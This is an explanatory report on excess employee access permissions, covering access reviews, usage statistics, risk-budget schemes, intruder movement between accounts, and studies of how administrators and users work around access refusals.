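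It also left many employees without permissions they needed. Some descriptions were missing or unclear. Some employees gave up access to an application because they did not know that the green button they clicked every day launched it. Others gave up an application that seemed irrelevant but that another program depended on.

Careful review was difficult because each user had hundreds of permissions, so a manager might have to review thousands. Suppose a manager has ten staff with 300 permissions each. At ten seconds per permission, the review would take 8 hours and 20 minutes, and ten seconds is too short to ask anyone what a permission is for.

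The bank also kept changing during the review. One group of 3,000 people had 1,000 changes to its organisational structure over a few months. In another group, 158 people changed jobs within a few weeks. The teams had to work from a snapshot of everyone's permissions to finish, and they updated it only a few times. A manager could therefore be confirming permissions for a job the employee had already left.

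When a reviewer decides to withdraw a permission, the employee keeps it until an administrator or a program removes it from the application. If the permission came from a role, the firm has to take the whole role away from the employee, create a narrower one, or remove the permission from everybody in the role. The employee may also have the same permission through a second role, and would then keep it after losing the first. To confirm that a withdrawal worked, someone has to check what the employee can still do, because the reviewer's form records only the decision.

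### How good are the reviewers?

A reviewer can mistakenly confirm a permission that an employee does not need or withdraw one that he does. To count these mistakes, researchers would need a separate and reliable account of what each job requires, which the investment bank did not have. Its figure of 30–50% measures how much the review removed, and a reviewer who deleted permissions at random could have produced the same figure. Sinclair and colleagues do not report how many employees were left without access they needed, or how many unneeded permissions remained.

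One of the bank's own staff pointed out that taking twice as many permissions from Alice as from Bob did not necessarily reduce her risk by twice as much. Staff also could not say how to compare a business unit in which everyone took part with one in which only half did. The review probably removed a lot of unneeded access, but good measurements of how often reviewers decide correctly seem to be lacking, at this bank and elsewhere.

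A language model could in principle take over some of the reading by comparing a job description with a list of permissions and suggesting which to withdraw. No one appears to have published a test of a language model reviewing employees' access. In the closest research, models decide individual requests. In *LLMAC* (2026), a model ruled on requests in a homework system, such as whether a user could review homework that had already been graded. It was 92–100% accurate on several kinds of request. The right answers followed from recorded facts, such as who wrote the homework and whether they had submitted it. A manager reviewing a three-year-old permission often has no such facts. *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?* (2025) covers permissions for phone apps and leaves access inside companies to future work.

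### Legal duties to check access

Some firms run reviews because auditors expect them. The investment bank's review covered the applications relevant to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 US law on the accuracy of companies' financial reports. The Act requires managers to assess their controls over financial reporting, and Sinclair and colleagues report that auditors checking compliance treat unnecessary access as a weakness. Enough people at the bank took part to satisfy the audit requirements, even though some business units showed little commitment. A firm can therefore pass an audit because enough people took part, without knowing whether its reviewers made the right decisions.

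Health rules can require checks on how staff use their access. Sweden's data protection authority, IMY, tells all care providers to log activity wherever they process patient data and to follow up those logs systematically. Its checklist, *Systematic follow-ups of logs*, is based on the country's Patient Data Act and on health regulations. According to Yeng and colleagues, Norway's code of conduct for the health sector requires care providers to check overrides, or self-authorised access, for abuse and to treat clear misuse as a data breach. The Norwegian Directorate of eHealth's *Fact sheet 14* also limits ordinary access to people with an official need for it. Given what Rostad and Edsberg found, a hospital with very frequent overrides would struggle to check each one properly.

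### Charging employees for risky access

Employees lose very little by using an override or keeping a permission they don't need. Since 2004, several researchers have proposed changing this by giving employees a limited budget for risky access.

The idea appeared in a December 2004 report by JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government. At the time, officials classified a document by the damage its disclosure could cause. JASON wanted to consider the chance that a particular use of the document would lead to a leak. It thought that showing a cleared person a document once on a secure screen was less risky than giving them a paper copy (The Washington Times, 2004).

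JASON proposed comparing such risks with a unit called a risk token. Parkinson and colleagues explain that one token would equal the risk of letting an average person with Secret clearance see one document, on screen only, for one day. Riskier forms of access would require more tokens. If a paper copy required ten, for example, an analyst with 200 tokens could view 200 documents on screen or take 20 home on paper, so she would have a reason to choose the screen whenever it was good enough. Her employer could renew her tokens each year, and if she ran out, she would have to ask her manager for more.

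Parkinson and colleagues describe several later designs based on this idea. Under a 2008 proposal, employees could buy and sell risk tokens. A 2010 proposal charged only for exceptional access and punished employees who used up their budgets. The most complete design in their account is budget-aware role-based access control, which Farzad Salim and colleagues developed in 2012 and 2013. Employees pay for permissions out of a budget that expires at the end of each round. They also pay for the weight of the role they use, so they have a reason to choose a less powerful one.

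If an employee wants a permission beyond her role, the system multiplies its price. Put simply,

price = *c* × *m*,

where *c* is the ordinary cost of the permission and *m* is greater than 1 for access beyond the role. Where separation of duties forbids the access, *m* is infinite. Suppose writing to a table costs 2 points. With a multiplier of 5, someone whose role does not include the permission would pay 10. The promoted clerk who can delete the records of cheques could not buy permission to write one at any price, while a colleague covering for a sick clerk could pay to write a few.

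An employee who uses up her budget comes to the auditors' attention. This could help with logs like those at the Norwegian hospitals, because auditors could start with the people who had used the most budget instead of reading millions of entries. A budget also limits how much risky access an employee can obtain in one round, whatever her intentions.

The designers themselves saw serious difficulties:

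- Employees would have to make many more decisions. A nurse or an analyst would have to consider, several times a day, whether a file was worth its price. Salim raised this concern about his own design, and JASON recommended supplying tokens with as little disruption as possible.
- Somebody would have to set a price for every task. Salim and colleagues found this a barrier to using their system. A large firm already struggles to describe its permissions clearly, and a price requires a judgement about risk as well.
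- Employees might spend whatever remained at the end of a round to avoid losing it. An employee with 60 points left on the last day has no reason to be careful with them.

The scheme also depends on employees wanting to avoid an audit. Someone who plans to resign next week and take the customer list may not care. Parkinson and colleagues think some of these objections are weaker for AI agents, which can compare prices without tiring.

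The agencies that used the existing system would also have to accept the tokens. The Federation of American Scientists (2004) agreed with JASON that the system was "broken", but noted that JASON's report had not considered how it served agencies' political and bureaucratic interests, or analysed the obstacles to replacing it.

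## How much excess access do employees hold, and what harm does it do?

The investment bank could not tell how many of the permissions it withdrew were unneeded, and larger studies have the same problem. Software can log each time someone uses a permission, but not whether their job requires it, so nearly all the available figures measure use rather than need. Most of these figures also come from companies that sell products for finding or removing unneeded access.

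### How many permissions go unused

The largest recent count comes from two software companies, Oso and Cyera. Oso sells software that decides what users may do inside an application, and Cyera sells software that finds and protects sensitive data. Oso's *96% of Enterprise Permissions Go Unused* (2026) covers 2.4 million workers who held 3.6 billion permissions, about 1,500 each. Over 90 days, the workers used 4% of those permissions.

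A permission in this study is an action on a type of resource, such as editing sales records. Oso's *The World Is Overpermissioned. That’s a Problem for AI Agents* (2026), an earlier version of the report, gives the example of a sales manager with eight permissions, including permission to view, edit and delete all 500 sales opportunities in her firm's system. In 90 days she views 15 opportunities and edits three. By Oso's method she used two of her eight permissions, or 25%, although she opened only 3% of the records. In a separate count of records, Oso and Cyera found that workers opened 9% of the sensitive data they could reach.

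Oso also reports that only 4 in 100 workers did anything in most applications, and that those who did used 17% of their permissions. These figures are hard to reconcile with its headline figure that 4% of all permissions were used. If every worker held the same number of permissions, 4% of workers using 17% of theirs would come to less than 1% of the total. Overall use would reach 4% only if the active workers held nearly a quarter of all permissions. The averages may also cover different sets of applications, but Oso does not explain how they fit together.

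Many of the unused permissions probably belong to people who never opened the application, and a firm can remove those by closing idle accounts. For people who do use an application, the relevant figure is the 83% of permissions that active workers left unused.

The sample is large but not random. Oso says the companies in it already invest in tools to manage access, so other firms may well have more excess access. The earlier version's definition of "user" includes software services and AI agents, so some of the 2.4 million "workers" may not be people.

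Some permissions matter much more than others. According to Oso, 31% of workers can modify or delete sensitive data, and 13% can reach regulated data, such as health and financial records. *96% of Enterprise Permissions Go Unused* (2026), Cyera's account of the same study, says 31% can modify or delete the regulated data, which cannot be right if only 13% can reach it. Cyera also examined Salesforce, a widely used system for customer records. In most organisations about 5% of users were administrators, but in several the share was nearly 30%. This is better evidence of excess than the headline figure, because it is hard to imagine a firm where three in ten users need to administer the customer database.

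Microsoft had published figures on permission use in cloud platforms before Oso released its study, which Oso believes is the first of how people use permissions in practice. Microsoft's *2023 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* drew on more than 500 risk assessments and found that accounts used 1% of the permissions granted to them. Over 60% of accounts had used none in the previous 90 days. Microsoft's *2024 State of Multicloud Security Report* found that 209 million accounts used 2% of their permissions in 2023. Both reports advertised a Microsoft product for finding and withdrawing unused permissions.

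Both figures include accounts that belong to software, such as apps and scripts. People owned only 34.5 million of the 209 million accounts. The percentages are low partly because the list of possible permissions is so long. Microsoft counted about 51,000 in 2023, and in both reports more than half of the accounts could do everything in their firm's cloud. An account that held every permission could use 1,000 different ones and still have used less than 2%. The change from 1% to 2% means little, since the two reports cover different samples and rounding alone could make a small rise look like a doubling.

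Sinclair and colleagues report the only figure here on whether people need the access they have. During their 2007 study of banks, people told them of cases in which 50–90% of those with access to a particular data store also had old access to information they no longer needed. The researchers did not check this, and the people who told them may have picked striking cases. The figure is also a share of people, so an employee with one leftover permission counts the same as an employee with a hundred.

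| Source | What it covers | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oso and Cyera | Permissions of 2.4 million workers in business applications | 90 days | 4% used |
| Oso and Cyera | Permissions of workers active in an application | 90 days | 17% used |
| Microsoft | Cloud permissions of people and software, over 500 assessments | Not stated | 1% used |
| Microsoft | Cloud permissions of people and software, 209 million accounts | 2023 | 2% used |
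| Sinclair and colleagues | People with access to certain data stores at banks | Reported in 2007 | 50–90% had some access they no longer needed |

### Why unused does not mean unneeded

Suppose Tom, the accounts clerk, needs a certain permission once a year on average, at random times. The number of times he needs it in *t* days then follows a Poisson distribution with mean *t*/365, and the chance that he does not need it at all is

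*P*(no use in *t* days) = e^(−*t*/365).

For a 90-day log this is e^(−90/365), or about 78%. The log will probably show no use of a permission that his job requires. If he needs it *k* times a year on average, the chance becomes e^(−*kt*/365):

| How often the job needs the permission, on average | Chance of no use in 90 days | Chance of no use in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Once in five years | 95% | 82% |
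| Once a year | 78% | 37% |
| Four times a year | 37% | 2% |
| Once a month | 5% | Less than 0.01% |

The firm would need three years of logs to have a 95% chance of seeing Tom use a permission that he uses once a year on average, and by then he may have a different job. Logs can also miss tasks that follow the calendar. If he closes the annual accounts every January, a log from April to June will never show it.

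These odds matter when a firm withdraws every permission that its logs show nobody used. Suppose a department has 1,000 permissions. Its staff use 200 of them every week, need another 100 about once a year each, and do not need the other 700. After 90 days, the log shows no use of the 700 or of about 78 of the 100. If the firm withdraws all 778, it removes the entire excess, but 78 of the withdrawals, about one in ten, are mistakes. Staff would need about 49 of those 78 permissions at least once over the next year. If the firm waited for a full year of logs, it would make only about 37 mistakes, but it would leave the 700 unneeded permissions in place nine months longer.

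Workers could notice if their firm revoked their unused access, though Cyera claims that firms can do this "without anyone noticing". The average worker in Cyera's study held about 1,500 permissions and left about 1,440 unused. If the worker needed even one in a hundred of those unused permissions once a year on average, they would need about nine of them in the year after the firm revoked them.

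Removing a permission by mistake does less damage if the employee can get it back quickly. Microsoft recommends trimming permissions according to past use and granting others on demand, as in Lena's just-in-time request. Tom would then lose a few minutes once a year. Granting permissions on demand suits routine tasks better than emergencies, when the approval system may also be down.

Oso describes a customer support team of 200 people who can all open 50,000 customer records. In 90 days they open 4,000 of them and leave the other 46,000, or 92%, untouched. Nobody could have named the 4,000 in advance, because support staff open the record of whichever customer gets in touch. The firm therefore can't tell which access to remove just by looking at which records went unopened. It could instead limit access by circumstance, for example by letting an employee open a customer's record only while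 that customer has an open support case.

Logs can also make excess access look necessary, because people use permissions they should not have. The promoted clerk who still writes cheques at busy times appears in the log as an active user, so removing unused permissions would not resolve the conflict between his permissions. A nurse who looks up her neighbours' records also appears as an active user.

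No published study appears to have used logs to trim employees' permissions and then counted both the excess permissions that remained and the needed ones that were removed. The closest is a 2009 study at Microsoft Research, which measured how trimming would affect an intruder but only roughly accounted for the access staff need.

### How an intruder moves between accounts

Dunagan, Zheng and Simon (2009), in *Heat-ray*, studied what they called an identity snowball attack. When an employee logs in, her computer usually receives a digital ticket that lets it act for her on other machines, so she does not have to keep typing her password. An intruder who controls the computer can use the ticket too. An attack might go like this:

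1. An intruder takes over Tom's laptop, perhaps through a malicious attachment. Tom is logged in, so the laptop holds his ticket.
2. Tom belongs to a large group of staff who all have administrator rights on a demonstration machine. Someone granted those rights before a presentation, when the presenter had not yet been chosen, and forgot to withdraw them.
3. The intruder uses Tom's ticket to take control of the demonstration machine.
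4. Lena, the database administrator, logs in to that machine to update it. The intruder copies her ticket.
5. Lena has administrator rights on 400 servers, and the intruder can now take over those as well.

Tom may never have used his rights on the demonstration machine, or even known about them. In a usage study they would count as dormant permissions, but the intruder used them to get from a clerk's laptop to the firm's servers. When an intruder uses Tom's effective authority, it includes everything Lena can do.

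Dunagan and colleagues modelled these routes as a graph. Its nodes are machines, accounts and groups, and an arrow from one node to another means that whoever controls the first can control the second. There are four kinds of arrow:

- from a machine to an account that has logged in to it;
- from an account to a group it belongs to;
- from an account to a machine it can administer;
- from a group to a machine its members can administer.

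If a path of arrows leads from Tom's laptop to a server, an intruder on the laptop can reach the server. Removing Tom's group from the demonstration machine deletes one arrow and every path through it.

### How much does removing a few permissions help?

The researchers built this graph for one large, unnamed organisation from 8.5 days of login records in March 2007. The graph had 197,631 machines, 91,563 accounts, 62,725 groups and about 4.5 million arrows. They picked 1,000 machines at random from those where someone had logged in, and calculated how far an intruder could get from each. From 981 of them, the intruder could reach more than 1,000 other machines.

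In another calculation, they assumed that each ticket disappeared as soon as the person had logged in, which favours the defenders. An intruder starting from the typical machine could still reach over 700 machines within a day and over 1,000 within four days.

The Heat-ray program looks for small sets of changes that would break many paths at once. An administrator accepts or rejects each suggestion, and the program learns from the answers which kinds of change are practical. Some of the changes in this study took administrator rights away from overly large groups. Others rewrote automated scripts that logged in to many machines with a powerful account and left its ticket on each one. The rest had people with powerful accounts log in only on a few secure machines.

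In the first round, the researchers accepted changes to the rights of nine groups and to 69 scripts. The number of machines from which an intruder could reach more than 1,000 others fell from 981 to 453. After ten rounds it was 41, 96% fewer than at the start. The program had made 9,000 suggestions, and the researchers judged 1,745 of them practical. The whole process took less than three hours.

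Only the first kind of change is least privilege in the strict sense, because the other two limit where powerful credentials are exposed and leave the permissions as they were. The researchers also tested simpler rules, which help to separate the effects:

| Change | Starting machines, out of 1,000, from which an intruder could reach over 1,000 others |
|---|---|
| None | 981 |
| Remove the administrator rights of 167 groups | At least 503 |
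| Limit powerful accounts to logging in on one machine each | At least 776 |
| Both of these rules | At least 240 |
| Ten rounds of Heat-ray | 41 |

Removing permissions from 167 groups, fewer than 0.3% of the total, nearly halved the number of dangerous starting points. The researchers found these groups by multiplying each group's number of members by the number of machines it could administer. Choosing groups by size alone was almost useless, since only 2.4% of the 3,000 biggest had administrator rights on any machine. A firm could therefore slow an intruder far more by withdrawing a few of the right permissions than by withdrawing a huge number of unused ones, so the percentage of permissions that go unused is a poor guide to how much a firm's cuts have slowed an intruder.

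These results come from a model in which the researchers assumed that administrator rights on a machine are enough to take it over. They had confirmed some of the takeover methods in a controlled setting, but admitted that a firewall, for instance, can sometimes block them. They analysed only one organisation, with the computers it had in 2007.

The study also provides little evidence about the shortfall. Where too large a group could administer a machine, the researchers gave the rights back only to accounts that had logged in to it during the 8.5 days. By the same formula as before, a log that short has a 76% chance of missing a need that arises once a month on average, and a 30% chance of missing one that arises once a week. The researchers asked the organisation's administrators which kinds of change would be harmless, but did not make the changes and count how many people lost access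 they needed. Although the fall from 981 to 41 is good evidence that a few permissions can do most of the harm, it only weakly supports the claim that a firm could remove them without disrupting anyone's work.

### Stolen credentials at Twitter

In July 2020, attackers took over the accounts of some of Twitter's best-known users. According to the company's account, quoted in Lanterman (2020), the attackers telephoned a small number of employees and tricked them into giving up their credentials. Some of these employees had no permission to use the tools for managing users' accounts, but the attackers used their credentials to enter Twitter's internal systems and learn about its processes. An attacker can therefore use the credentials of an employee without dangerous permissions to find out who has them.

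*Sources Say More Than 1,000 People at Twitter Had Ability to Aid* (Menn, Paul and Satter, 2020) cites two former employees who said that more than a thousand Twitter staff and contractors had access earlier that year to tools that could change a user's account settings and hand control of the account to someone else.

Twitter disputed that this was excessive. A spokeswoman quoted by Claims Journal (2020), an insurance news site, said that employees and contractors had access only to the tools they needed for their jobs, which included permission to reset passwords. The article also reports that Jack Dorsey, then chief executive, told investors that the company had fallen behind on protecting its staff from this kind of trickery and on "restrictions on our internal tools".

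The only evidence is company statements and interviews with former staff, which do not show how many of the thousand people needed the tools. If only 200 did, least privilege would have removed 800 targets. But the attackers needed to deceive only one person with the right permissions, and they would still have had 200 people to try. If all thousand needed the tools, as the spokeswoman's statement implies, Twitter was already following least privilege when the attack succeeded.

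### Privileged users at the NSA

Between August 2012 and May 2013, Edward Snowden, a US National Security Agency (NSA) contractor in Hawaii, copied about 1.5 million classified and sensitive documents. The agency responded to the leak with 40 security measures called the Secure-the-Net initiatives. The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016) examined seven of them that concerned privileged users, meaning people with more access than normal work requires. *Watchdog* (2017), an article on the government technology news site FCW, covered the audit when it became public.

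One of the seven measures was to reduce the number of privileged users. The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General found that the NSA did not know how many privileged users it had before the reduction began. Officials said they had listed them in a manually kept spreadsheet, which they no longer had. The agency then withdrew privileged access from a group of users and required them to reapply by email, with a justification, between July and September 2013. Other privileged users did not have to reapply. The NSA recorded the reduction as complete in July 2013, but the number of privileged users rose steadily once people began to re-enrol.

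The agency had the same difficulty with its data transfer agents, the staff authorised to move data on and off its systems with removable media such as USB drives. It kept its list of these agents by hand, and the list had become corrupted in the months before the leak. In January 2014 it told everyone who wanted this authority to apply for it. Officials declared a reduction because the number of requests was lower than the agency's earlier estimate, which it had no records to support, but the number of agents rose over the following year.

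Censors removed the numbers from the public version, so readers cannot tell how large the increases were. The increases also do not prove that the new users had excess access. Making people reapply probably removed some permissions they needed, and part of the rise may have been the agency replacing them. The NSA replied that the demands of its missions changed daily and that it had to balance them against security. The auditors complained that the agency had not worked out how many privileged users its missions required, so it could not tell whether it had too many. They recommended that it periodically compare the number it had with the number it needed, and make its approvers follow a consistent process.

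The audit assessed the NSA's security fixes, and it shows how hard it can be to reduce access even after a very damaging leak, in an agency whose work depends on secrecy. It did not try to establish which of the contractor's permissions his job had required, so it cannot show how much of the leak a stricter policy would have prevented.

### How often do insiders misuse their access?

Verizon, a US telecoms company that also sells security services, publishes an annual analysis of data breaches. In its *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, privilege misuse, in which people abuse access they legitimately hold, accounts for 3% of breaches, down from 7% in the 2025 edition and 8% in 2024. *Top Takeaways from the 2026 Verizon Data Breach Investigations Report*, a summary by SpyCloud, which sells protection against stolen credentials, puts the total at more than 22,000 breaches between November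 2024 and October 2025. About 660 of those would therefore involve privilege misuse.

A smaller share may not mean fewer cases. Verizon's system intrusion category, which covers more complex hacking attacks, grew from 36% to 61% over the same three editions, and that alone would shrink the share of everything else. Some misuse also goes unnoticed, especially when employees read something they are allowed to open.

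People inside the organisation played a part in 12% of breaches, down from 18% a year earlier, according to *Verizon DBIR 2026*, a summary by the security company Positive Technologies. This includes accidents as well as deliberate misuse. Ordinary users made up 75% of these insiders and system administrators 19%. Since ordinary users greatly outnumber administrators at most firms, any one administrator is probably more likely to be involved in a breach than any one ordinary user.

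Verizon's 3% figure covers only misuse by insiders, so it does not measure how often excess access makes a breach worse. It leaves out cases where an outsider steals Tom's credentials and uses permissions that Tom never needed. The Center for Internet Security's *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR* cites the report's finding that in 83% of incidents where attackers gained higher privileges, they did not exploit a software vulnerability. The Center, which publishes recommended security settings, blames badly chosen settings, excessive permissions and stolen credentials. Because the 83% combines these causes, it suggests that excess permissions often help outsiders but does not show how often.

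### Misuse of access that the job requires

Sinclair and colleagues describe a trader at a bank who can see the holdings of other traders' clients as well as her own. She could use this information to trade against the other traders' clients for her own profit. Least privilege would prevent this by limiting her access to her own clients' holdings. It could not stop her from trading against her own clients, because she has to see their holdings to do her job.

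The same limit applied at Twitter, where somebody had to reset passwords for users who were locked out. Anyone who can do that can also give an account to a thief, whether for money or because the thief has deceived them. Even after ten rounds of Heat-ray, 41 of the 1,000 starting machines still gave an intruder access to more than 1,000 others. Dunagan and colleagues doubted that the number could fall to zero, because people with important administrative duties have to log in somewhere.

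Twitter could have required two employees to approve any change to a prominent user's account. The NSA introduced a two-person rule for its data centres and machine rooms, where administrators have to get close to the equipment to do their work. But auditors who visited four sites found unlocked server racks at three of them.

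## Why do organisations fail to keep employees' access to the minimum?

The NSA set out to reduce its privileged users without working out how many its missions required. Many firms know just as little about how much access ordinary jobs require. Sinclair (2013), in *Access Control In and For the Real World*, drew on 52 participants at four companies in finance, software and healthcare, and called current practice "dysfunctional at best". She blamed assumptions behind access control that do not hold in real organisations. One of these is probably the assumption that somebody knows what access each employee needs.

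Most of the evidence about causes comes from interviews, which can show how excess access arises but not how much each cause contributes to it.

### Copying a colleague's permissions

Suppose Tom's firm hires a second accounts clerk, Nadia. Her manager knows that she will enter invoices and chase late payments, but in the access software he has to choose from hundreds of permissions with unhelpful names. The quickest solution is to copy Tom's permissions, since he can do the job with them. Sinclair and colleagues describe this as common at large investment banks, where new or transferred employees would often ask for a copy of the permissions of whoever in the department had the most.

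Copying a colleague's permissions lets a new employee start work on the first day, but it also copies permissions the colleague no longer needs. Say the job needs 40 permissions and Tom has 55, because he kept 15 from old projects. Nadia starts with his 55. She gets five more while helping to install a new payments system, and the next clerk copies her 60. A third of those have nothing to do with the job, and nobody decided that an accounts clerk should have them. If the firm always copies the person with the most access and never removes anything, every new employee starts with the highest total in the department, and that total never falls.

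The manager could look for the minimum by removing one permission at a time and waiting for something to break. If Tom uses a permission only for a task he does once a year, the manager might have to wait a year to find out that Tom needs it. Some permissions matter only because another program depends on them, as staff at the investment bank discovered after its access review. Even an employee who does a job every day can't reliably list the permissions it uses.

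A cautious manager could instead copy the permissions of the colleague who does the whole job with the fewest. That would stop the total from rising with each new clerk, but the manager would first have to confirm that this colleague does the whole job, including tasks that come up once a year.

### Several managers and changing jobs

In a simple hierarchy, each employee has one boss who can approve and withdraw her access. But many banks and professional firms use a matrix structure, in which an employee reports to different managers for different projects. Sinclair and colleagues found managers with titles such as functional manager, engagement manager and review manager, and some people had to ask who owned a file or who should approve access to it. Where no manager was clearly responsible, IT staff tended to grant whatever access people asked for, and could not tell when it was no longer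 needed.

This structure makes access easier to grant than to withdraw. If an analyst has three managers, any one of them can say that she needs a client's files, but the firm can't safely withdraw her access until it knows that none of the three still needs her to have it.

Jobs also change faster than anyone updates permissions. Employees at investment banks often moved between teams, sometimes across boundaries meant to keep information separate. Their old permissions rarely disappeared when they moved, and IT staff joked that they could trace a person's career by reading the list of their permissions.

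*Real Life Challenges in Access-control Management* (Bauer, Cranor and colleagues, 2009) gives an extreme example. In 2008 the bank Société Générale reported a trading loss of $7.2 billion. An employee had moved from monitoring trades to making them, and the bank had not removed his old access rights. He used those rights, and what he had learned about the monitoring, to trade far beyond the bank's limits. The paper does not separate the effects of his access and his knowledge, so it is unclear from this case how much of the loss the bank would have avoided by removing his old access.

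### Administrators who do not know what to change

Bauer and colleagues interviewed 13 people who managed access at two universities and three non-profit organisations. They found that the people who decided who should have access usually didn't change the settings themselves. For example, a head of department might know that a researcher had left a project but have no way to check whether the researcher could still open its files. The administrator who managed the settings might see the researcher's name on the access list and not know that the researcher had left.

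Six of the 13 described times when nobody had told them about a staff change. One of them, Ralf (a pseudonym), ran the network at an organisation with about 1,200 employees. He tried to disable a leaver's account as soon as he heard they had left. Departments then complained because they had wanted the replacement to use that account. The replacement would have had all the leaver's permissions, and the logs would have recorded the replacement's actions under the leaver's name.

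People who were sent lists of who had access did not always read them. An administrator at one organisation sent out lists every month. At another, two administrators regularly received such lists but checked them only once or twice a year, though they said they would like to check more often. When they did check, they occasionally found people who should not have had access.

Narrow access also creates work for administrators. On Ralf's file server, each project group shared a folder. When two employees wanted to keep a document from the rest of their group, he had to make another folder for them, and he told people that he might do this once but not five times. Four of the administrators tried to ban exceptions. An administrator at one security-conscious organisation refused to add any to his door system, so the guards there kept a separate list of people they could let into certain rooms.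 As a result, the door system did not show all the rooms that people could enter.

Some organisations had solved part of the problem. At one university, the swipe-card system took its data from the registrar's records, so people lost their general access automatically when they left. This works because the registrar records who is a student or a member of staff for its own purposes. No office records when a researcher stops needing a particular folder.

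The sample was small and included no commercial firms, and eight of the 11 interviews concerned doors and keys. Excess access is probably easier to notice with doors than with files. One administrator said that a few times a year, someone would spot an unexpected person in a room and email to ask whether that person was allowed in. If an employee opens the wrong folder, nobody notices unless they read the log.

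### Repairs that grant too much

Excess access can also begin with a legitimate complaint. Suppose Tom cannot open a report he needs. His administrator could satisfy him by letting him read that one report, adding him to a group that can read the whole folder, letting everyone in the firm read it, or switching off the permission check.

In *How do system administrators resolve access-denied issues in the real world?* (2017), Xu and colleagues collected real cases in which a system had refused access, and checked whether the administrator's solution had also created a security weakness. *From Paranoia to Compliance* (Busch, Klostermeyer and colleagues, 2026) reports that there were 486 cases, some of them from question-and-answer websites. *Multiview* (Shen, Shan and Zhou, 2023) reports that the solution introduced a security misconfiguration in 38.1% of cases.

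Xu and colleagues attribute many of these mistakes to trial and error. An administrator changes a setting, checks whether the user can get in, and changes another if he can't. This check detects when the user has too little access, but not when half the firm has gained access too. Xu and colleagues argue that administrators work this way largely because the software gives them too little information about why it refused the request. Advice from strangers can make matters worse. In one case that Shen and colleagues found, the most popular answer to a question about the Apache web server was to turn off its access control completely.

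The 38.1% can't be generalised to all refused requests, because people tend to post questions online when they are stuck, so the sample probably contains more difficult cases than an ordinary week's work. Difficult cases are still common, however. Busch and colleagues examined 316 online posts about securing computer systems and found that access control was among the most challenging subjects. An article from the Internet Society reports that authentication and access control were the most common difficulty in posts about configuring cloud services.

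### Checking a repair before making it

Shen and colleagues built a program, Multiview, to show administrators the effects of a repair before they make it. It works on a copy of the system:

1. It switches off protection in one part of the system at a time and repeats the refused request, to find the rules responsible.
2. It loosens those rules in different ways, by changing who may act, on what, or how.
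3. If two changes both solve the problem and one clearly grants less, it discards the other.
4. It replays requests from other users before and after each remaining change, and lists the ones with a different result.

The administrator then chooses among the changes that are left.

The researchers tested these reports on 11 professionals and nine graduate students. Each participant had up to 30 minutes to try to solve each of five problems based on real cases. They worked on a virtual machine with all the logs and settings, and could search the web. Each participant received Multiview's report for two or three problems, assigned at random, so that ten people attempted each problem with the report and ten without. A security expert then judged whether each solution was safe in the circumstances described.

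| Cause of the refusal | Insecure solutions without the report | Insecure solutions with the report |
|---|---|---|
| User not in the right group for a shared file | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Server not allowed to pass through a folder | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| User not in the right group on a web server | 7 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| User's address blocked by mistake | 6 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Rules combined with the wrong logic | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
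| All five problems | 22 of 50 (44%) | 1 of 50 (2%) |

Participants with the report also finished 62% faster on average.

In the problem with the most mistakes, a student volunteer at a university needed to read this year's applications. Four people without the report added the volunteer to the group of admissions officers, who could also open financial records. Two let every student read the applications, and two loosened file permissions that had nothing to do with the refusal. In the folder problem, three people let every user of the machine pass through all the folders on the path, using commands copied from online forums. The one person who made a mistake with the report ignored the list of effects and added the volunteer to the officers' group.

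The difference is large and the assignment was random, so the report very probably helped on these problems. Participants knew from the descriptions who should have access, yet without the report they still granted too much in 22 of 50 attempts. Knowing what a job needs is therefore not enough if the administrator can't see what a change will do. But Multiview assumes that the refused request is legitimate, and in practice an administrator may have no description to confirm this. It also has technical limits, and found useful changes in 89 of 112 real cases.

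*Testing Access-Control Configuration Changes for Web Applications* (2025) describes a similar tool, which lists the requests that a change would newly allow or refuse. In tests on 193 public configurations of popular web applications, it found 168 new vulnerabilities in 72 of them. The maintainers confirmed 54 and fixed 44. Here too, someone who knows the organisation has to decide whether each newly allowed request is intended.

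### How employees get round a refusal

Employees who lack a permission do not always wait for an administrator to grant it. Bartsch and Sasse (2012), in *How Users Bypass Access Control*, studied the experiences of 118 employees at a multinational company. The interviews covered compliance with security rules in general, and 75 of the employees brought up problems with access, according to the fuller account in *Broadening the Scope of Security Usability from the Individual to the Organizational* (Bartsch, 2012). Bartsch marked each problem in their remarks, along with its causes and effects.

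Missing permissions came up as a problem 40 times and excess permissions 16 times. Missing permissions may not have been more common, because employees notice every time they are refused access but may never notice a permission they don't use. Bartsch also warns that the counts are not representative because participants were partly self-selected.

Employees mentioned getting round access controls 58 times:

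| What employees did | Mentions |
|---|---|
| Shared a password | 21 |
| Sent a document by email or on a disc | 12 |
| Used a technical loophole, such as renaming an attachment | 6 |
| Used a private phone or computer | 6 |
| Made a copy where others could reach it | 3 |
| Asked a colleague with access to do the task | 3 |
| Other methods | 7 |

An employee who lacks one permission can end up with far too many by borrowing a colleague's password. Suppose Tom needs to look up one figure in the salary file and borrows Meera's password. He can now change salaries as well as read them, and he can use every other system that her password opens. The log will record his actions as Meera's. The firm's access table will still list Tom as having no access to salaries, so a count of permissions would miss the problem. Documents also leave the firm's control when employees email them. One large bank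 told Sinclair and colleagues that its security staff had realised much of its important data was in spreadsheets, not in the secure systems where they had expected it to be.

The employees Bartsch studied mostly obeyed the rules and felt uneasy when they broke them, but they complained about the effort of requesting a permission, the wait, and not knowing whom to ask. One said that colleagues shared passwords because "it can take so long, months, to get something through". Firmer warnings against sharing passwords would not have shortened the wait. A slow procedure also gives people a good reason to keep access they no longer use, since getting it back might take months.

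Access decisions could be careless even when the procedure was slow. *How users bypass access control* attributes problems to inexperienced decision-makers as well as long waits. In one group, the person who knew most about computers made the decisions. Some approvers had no general policy on who should have access, and others checked that a form was complete but not whether the person needed the permission.

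The company used two systems for sharing documents, which allowed Bartsch to compare central and local control. For shared folders, employees filled in a form that needed approval from their line manager and from the person responsible for the folder. For Microsoft SharePoint, they clicked a link that sent an email to somebody in the team or department that ran the site. Shared folders had 59 mentions of problems with the procedure and their effects, and SharePoint had 29. Shared folders had nine mentions of problems with the decisions themselves, and SharePoint had 23. These are small numbers of remarks and not measured rates, but they fit the complaint that central approval is slow and local approval is careless.

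### Who pays for a refusal and who pays for a breach

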